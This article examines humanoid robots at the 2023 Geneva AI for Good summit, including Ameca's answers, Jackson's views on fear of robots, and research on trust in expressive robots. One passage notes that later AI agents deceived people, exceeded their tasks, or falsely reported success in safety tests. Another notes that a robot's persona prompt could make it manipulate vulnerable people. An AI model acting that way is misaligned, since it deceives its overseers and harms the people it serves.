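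An unsigned blog post on Zbigatron attacked the BBC for treating AI as a "monolithic, single product". This criticism is harsh, since the headline refers to one robot. The post argues more convincingly that different robots run different programs, any of which may change tomorrow. An answer from Ameca in July 2023 is therefore weak evidence about other machines, or even about Ameca after its next software update.

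In its April advisory, ITU presented the summit as a way to show how new technology could support the Sustainable Development Goals, at a time when ChatGPT had greatly increased public interest in AI. Cartwright told reporters that robotics was "not yet as mainstream as AI" and that the organisers wanted to show AI in action. These are sensible aims, and a live session with unrehearsed questions is a fair way to pursue them. ITU also arranged a preview that offered journalists two hours with the developers, who could have explained how the machines worked.

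The format invited the coverage it received. Cartwright opened by telling reporters that they would not hear from a string of ITU spokespeople. "Instead, you will hear from, I think, nine robots," he said, according to the United Nations record. Reuters then described the robots as spokesmen. The robots faced the room as a panel, and reporters asked them what they intended, believed and felt. A language model asked about "you" will normally answer with "I", so these questions gave reporters quotable statements of intent whether or not any intent existed.

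The makers did little to break the illusion. Hanson disputed Sophia's claim about bias, but he directed his objection to Sophia, as if the two were debating. Goertzel asked Grace whether it was sure. Jackson could have explained the glance to the whole room in a sentence, though the session was ending and he had no reason to expect anyone would ask.

Desdemona's own creator prompted the line that PC Gamer found most chilling, the robot's call for a revolution. In Slashdot's transcript, the creator asks when Desdemona will spread its "message of beneficial AGI" to everyone on the planet. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Desdemona replies that it is time for the "AGI revolution", largely repeating its maker's slogan. PC Gamer presents this reply as an answer about regulation.

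ITU News defended the event the following week as "spontaneous, unscripted", without addressing the complaints about staging. The organisers had also wanted to show the robots' limitations. They succeeded with the people in the room, but hardly any of this reached the public. The three-minute video package that the UN offered to broadcasters leaves out all of Ameca's failures and the rebellion exchange.

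## Was Jackson right about fear of robots?

Jackson was mostly right about Ameca. There is no evidence that GPT-3 was planning anything, and a robot that consists of a head and shoulders has little physical ability to start an uprising. He is less persuasive about human likeness, which his company sells and which can mislead people even if the machine has no intentions. His claim that language models show no agency is also harder to defend now than when he made it.

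### Drones, warheads and chess

Jackson had been hearing about killer robots well before Geneva. Protothema's *A visit to the human factory* (2022) mentions angry emails accusing him of building machines that would one day overthrow humanity. In an interview for Airport Technology early that year, he told Frankie Youd that many people thought his robots were like the Terminator, the killer android of the films. He replied that technology that wanted to do harm "wouldn't bother to disguise itself as a human".

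Science Times' *Should Humans Be Afraid of AI Humanoids?* summarises a fuller version that Jackson gave to BBC Science Focus. He argued that an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would detonate warheads, because that is faster than sending robots to chase people with guns. Armed forces drop bombs from drones but don't use humanoids, and he thought people should worry about the drones. He called AI control of weapons a "terrible idea" and said that Engineered Arts had no defence projects and wanted none.

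Jackson makes humanoid robots, so he has an obvious interest in directing fear elsewhere, but he isn't alone in making this argument. The Conversation's *Killer robots will be nothing like the movies show* also locates the danger in increasingly autonomous drones, tanks, ships and submarines, whose algorithms are taking over decisions about what to track and destroy. These machines, which it describes as only a little more sophisticated than the robots in a hobby shop, would be no more dangerous with a face.

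Jackson's view of what humanoids are for supports the same conclusion. LBC's *Humanoid robots best suited for interaction and not chores, says robotics pioneer* (2023) reports his talk at a robotics conference in London that May. He said building humanoids for work such as unloading a dishwasher made no business sense, because the work is technically difficult and worth little. "It's about entertainment," he said. "It's about connection with people." He suggested that they could tell stories in care homes, help hotel guests check in, and play board games. His company planned to make its chess-playing robot lose most of its games, because the fun was in taking part.

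All this answers the fear of physical attack, but it does much less to answer the fear of manipulation, where Jackson's own remarks suggest a human face is an advantage. In February 2025 he called the face "one of the highest bandwidth communication tools" and said he could read a thousand words into every little gesture, according to the BBC's *Humanoid robot Ameca leaves public 'gobsmacked'*. Someone could use such a face to sell a bad investment to a lonely care-home resident. The robot would need no ill will, because whoever wrote its persona prompt could give it that goal.

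According to Science Times, Jackson also said that the real concern should be the software inside machines and the controls on it. This is a better argument than the one about disguise because it applies equally to an armed drone and a friendly robot receptionist.

Jackson was too quick to reassure people about their jobs. He told Youd that they should not be too afraid of being replaced, partly because no motor comes close to a human muscle. But that limitation protects furniture movers more than hotel receptionists, whose work he was proposing to give to robots a year later.

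### What Ameca's reassurance was worth

Jackson wrote in his email to Taylor that "language models do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad," and that he knew of no sign of "agency or sentience" in GPT-3. Agency usually means the capacity to pursue goals by acting, and sentience the capacity to feel. The Inquirer's *The world's most advanced robot, Ameca, sees a bright future* quotes him as saying that a robot's talk and facial expressions might make people think it was just like them, but that it was "nowhere near as clever as you" and had "the memory of a goldfish".

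If Jackson is right, Ameca's answer about rebellion should reassure nobody, because the robot had no intention either to rebel or to behave well. A threat would have been equally poor evidence of what it would do.

Ameca had given a much darker answer about five weeks earlier, at the London conference. Someone asked it to imagine a "nightmare scenario" involving AI and robots. It described robots so powerful that they could "control or manipulate humans without their knowledge", which might lead to an oppressive society that no longer respected people's rights. When the questioner asked whether this was a danger now, Ameca replied "Not yet" and recommended steps to ensure people used the technology responsibly.

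Accounts differ on who asked the question. NTD's *Newly Developed Humanoid Robot Warns About AI Creating 'Oppressive Society'* (2023) attributes it to a reporter. Al-Sibai's *Robot With Super Realistic Face Describes AI "Nightmare Scenario"* (2023) attributes it to the chief executive of Engineered Arts, though it calls him Will Johnson.

The robot was the same on both occasions, and the questions easily explain the difference in tone. One was a request for a nightmare, and the other was an accusation of disloyalty, which invited a denial. Al-Sibai called the London exchange "pretty textbook ChatGPT" and could imagine the chatbot giving a nearly identical answer on a computer screen.

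Ameca's warning still deserves slightly more weight than its reassurance. Anyone can look for evidence on whether machines could manipulate people without their knowledge, without relying on Ameca. "I am very happy with my current situation" can be true only if Ameca has feelings. On Jackson's account, the warning is a fair summary of things people have written about AI, and the claim to be happy is false.

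Ameca's other remarks about itself are no more reliable. Charles's *Good News!* reports that in an earlier video it said it was "feeling a bit down at the moment" after a tough week. When Jackson asked about the scariest moment of its life, it said it had seen a ghost in its bedroom as a child. The headline of *Good News!* has Ameca promising that robots will never take over the world, and Quartz reports that at a Bloomberg technology conference it interrupted its interviewer to deny that humans should fear it. Repeating the denial adds no evidence, since similar models tend to give similar answers to similar questions.

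Al-Sibai also noticed that Ameca gave "an uncanny annoyed look" before describing its nightmare, although nobody in London had accused it of anything. This somewhat supports Jackson's explanation that the glance in Geneva was a routine movement during the response delay, but one writer's impression of a face is weak evidence.

Jackson overstated one point when he told Youd that robots "just do what they're programmed to do". This is true of his example, a simple piece of code that makes a robot pay attention to a hand without understanding what a hand is. But it describes a language model poorly, because a model can produce sentences its developers never wrote or expected. A robot running one can therefore surprise its maker without having any intentions.

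His remark about agency also needs updating. Models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, so they pursue goals in a practical sense, whether or not they feel anything. In safety tests, some have also deceived people or gone beyond their assigned tasks. This behavior doesn't require resentment or any other emotion. If training rewards a model for appearing to have finished a task, it can learn to report success falsely. But these findings concern much later models with far more scope to act. In Geneva, GPT-3 only composed replies, and a separate instruction from Engineered Arts moved the eyes, so deception by later models is no reason to think the eye movement was intentional.

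### Selling the likeness

Engineered Arts' advertising is awkward for Jackson, because a company that sells rapport with a machine can hardly complain when people conclude that the machine has a mind. The company promoted Ameca Desktop with the slogan "Express, Emote, Impress" and claimed that lifelike motion and facial expression meant Ameca "can strike an instant rapport with anybody". It also described its robots as "True-to-life human characters that make jaws hit the floor".

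Jackson understands the effect well. In The New Yorker's *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human*, he describes technology that makes eye contact, recognises your expressions and follows the thread of your conversation, and asks, "how does that feel?" He also asks Ameca questions that encourage people to treat its output as opinion. In *Imitation game*, an article for The Engineer, Wade watched him ask whether robots were better than humans and whether Ameca was stronger than he was, and Ameca suggested arm wrestling. If Al-Sibai identified the questioner correctly, Jackson also asked for the nightmare scenario.

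In the company's defence, it is open about what its robots are. On the same web page where it promises dropped jaws, it names the language models behind the conversation, warns that speech recognition struggles with sarcasm and tone of voice, and states that artificial general intelligence of the kind seen in films "sadly does not quite exist yet". It also made Ameca grey and left its mechanics showing. Jackson told Wade that they wanted it to be "very obviously a robot". He told the BBC that people accept robots more readily as they become more human-like, but that acceptance drops sharply when the resemblance gets very close. At that point, he said, "you've started to blur the line between what's human and what's robot."

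Human-like cues are also useful. In the Wisconsin experiment with Nao, people interrupted the robot less when it looked away at the right moments. Similar cues might have helped Ameca, which was interrupted in Geneva. Jackson wants robots to read such cues as well as give them. He told Youd that if a robot looks at someone in an airport and the person looks away, it should give up because that person isn't interested.

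This defence clears Engineered Arts of lying about Ameca, but it does less to prevent misunderstanding, because hardly anyone who sees a viral clip reads the manufacturer's website. Grey skin stops people from mistaking Ameca for a human, but viewers in July 2023 already knew it was a robot and suspected it of hiding something. Jackson told Wade that Ameca got "much, much more reaction" than earlier models because it was obviously a robot, and that its lifelike movement then made it captivating. A maker who wants people to both enjoy and understand the illusion has to explain it in the demonstration or video itself.

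Other makers have gone further than Jackson. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the Swiss company RB Labs showed Robert the Robot, which wore a suit and tie and had a screen for a face. Wright (2026) reports in *Finally, a Robot Designed to Make Chatting With Mark Zuckerberg Feel Natural* that the screen alternated between images of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Zuckerberg, and that the company designed the robot to mimic the subtle facial cues of human conversation.

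### What happens when an expressive robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), published in Science Robotics, tested whether such cues change how people respond to a robot's errors. Participants talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". The other half met one that stayed motionless but otherwise said the same things. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

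Each man had three sessions with the robot. They chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel or music, then did two tasks together. In one, the participant chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper gave sensible advice in the first two sessions. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically and asked the participant to repeat himself.

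The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and influence by counting how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also recorded brain activity with a sensor on the forehead and used saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding.

| After the errors began | Expressive Pepper | Motionless Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Trust reported by participants | Fell sharply | Fell sharply |
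| Oxytocin | Rose | Rose |
| Activity in brain areas used for social reasoning | Rose | No similar rise |
| Link between higher oxytocin and lower trust | Appeared as part of a longer chain | The chain did not appear |

Overall, Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The chain in the last row, from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to influence, came from exploratory analyses, which are better suited to suggesting explanations than confirming them. The researchers interpret the results to mean that people treated the expressive robot's errors as breaches of social rules and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

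Some accounts of the experiment overstate how much a robot's expressiveness harms trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Fortune published the researchers' own article as *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). The text of the Popular Science version, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, is more carefully worded and states that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive. The difference was in how participants' brains handled the errors.

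The rise in oxytocin may also have another explanation: the men in the Pepper experiment may have been stressed by a robot that kept interrupting them. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, a paper on an earlier experiment with a robot seal, notes that stress and even an unfamiliar laboratory can raise oxytocin. In that experiment, oxytocin fell in people who interacted with the seal, and those with the lowest levels were most keen to meet it again. Topoglu and colleagues prefer to interpret the rise in the Pepper experiment as a sign of vigilance towards a partner who breaks the rules. Their additional checks, including one that varied the order of good and bad sessions, gave the pattern only "small, directionally consistent support".

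The experiment is most relevant to the people in the room in Geneva. Ameca had an expressive face, and it interrupted the reporter from Qatar, misunderstood questions and made irrelevant remarks, much as Pepper did in its third session. The reporter had good reason to lose patience with it.

Unlike the experiment's participants, most viewers of the clip saw a few seconds of someone else's conversation, without the earlier mistakes, and had no decision to make on Ameca's advice. The experiment also measured trust in a robot's suggestions rather than fear of what robots might do, and it tested eye contact, gestures and nods together, so we can't infer from it how viewers reacted to one sideways look.

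*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* is more relevant to Ameca's glance, because it deals with a robot that seems to think. People found a Pepper robot more animated and intelligent when it spoke its "thoughts" aloud. Their trust rose after the interaction whether or not it did so. A sign of thinking can evidently make a robot seem to have more of a mind without making people trust it more, which fits the reaction to Ameca fairly well. A direct test would show one group of viewers the original Geneva clip and another group the same clip with the eye movement edited out.
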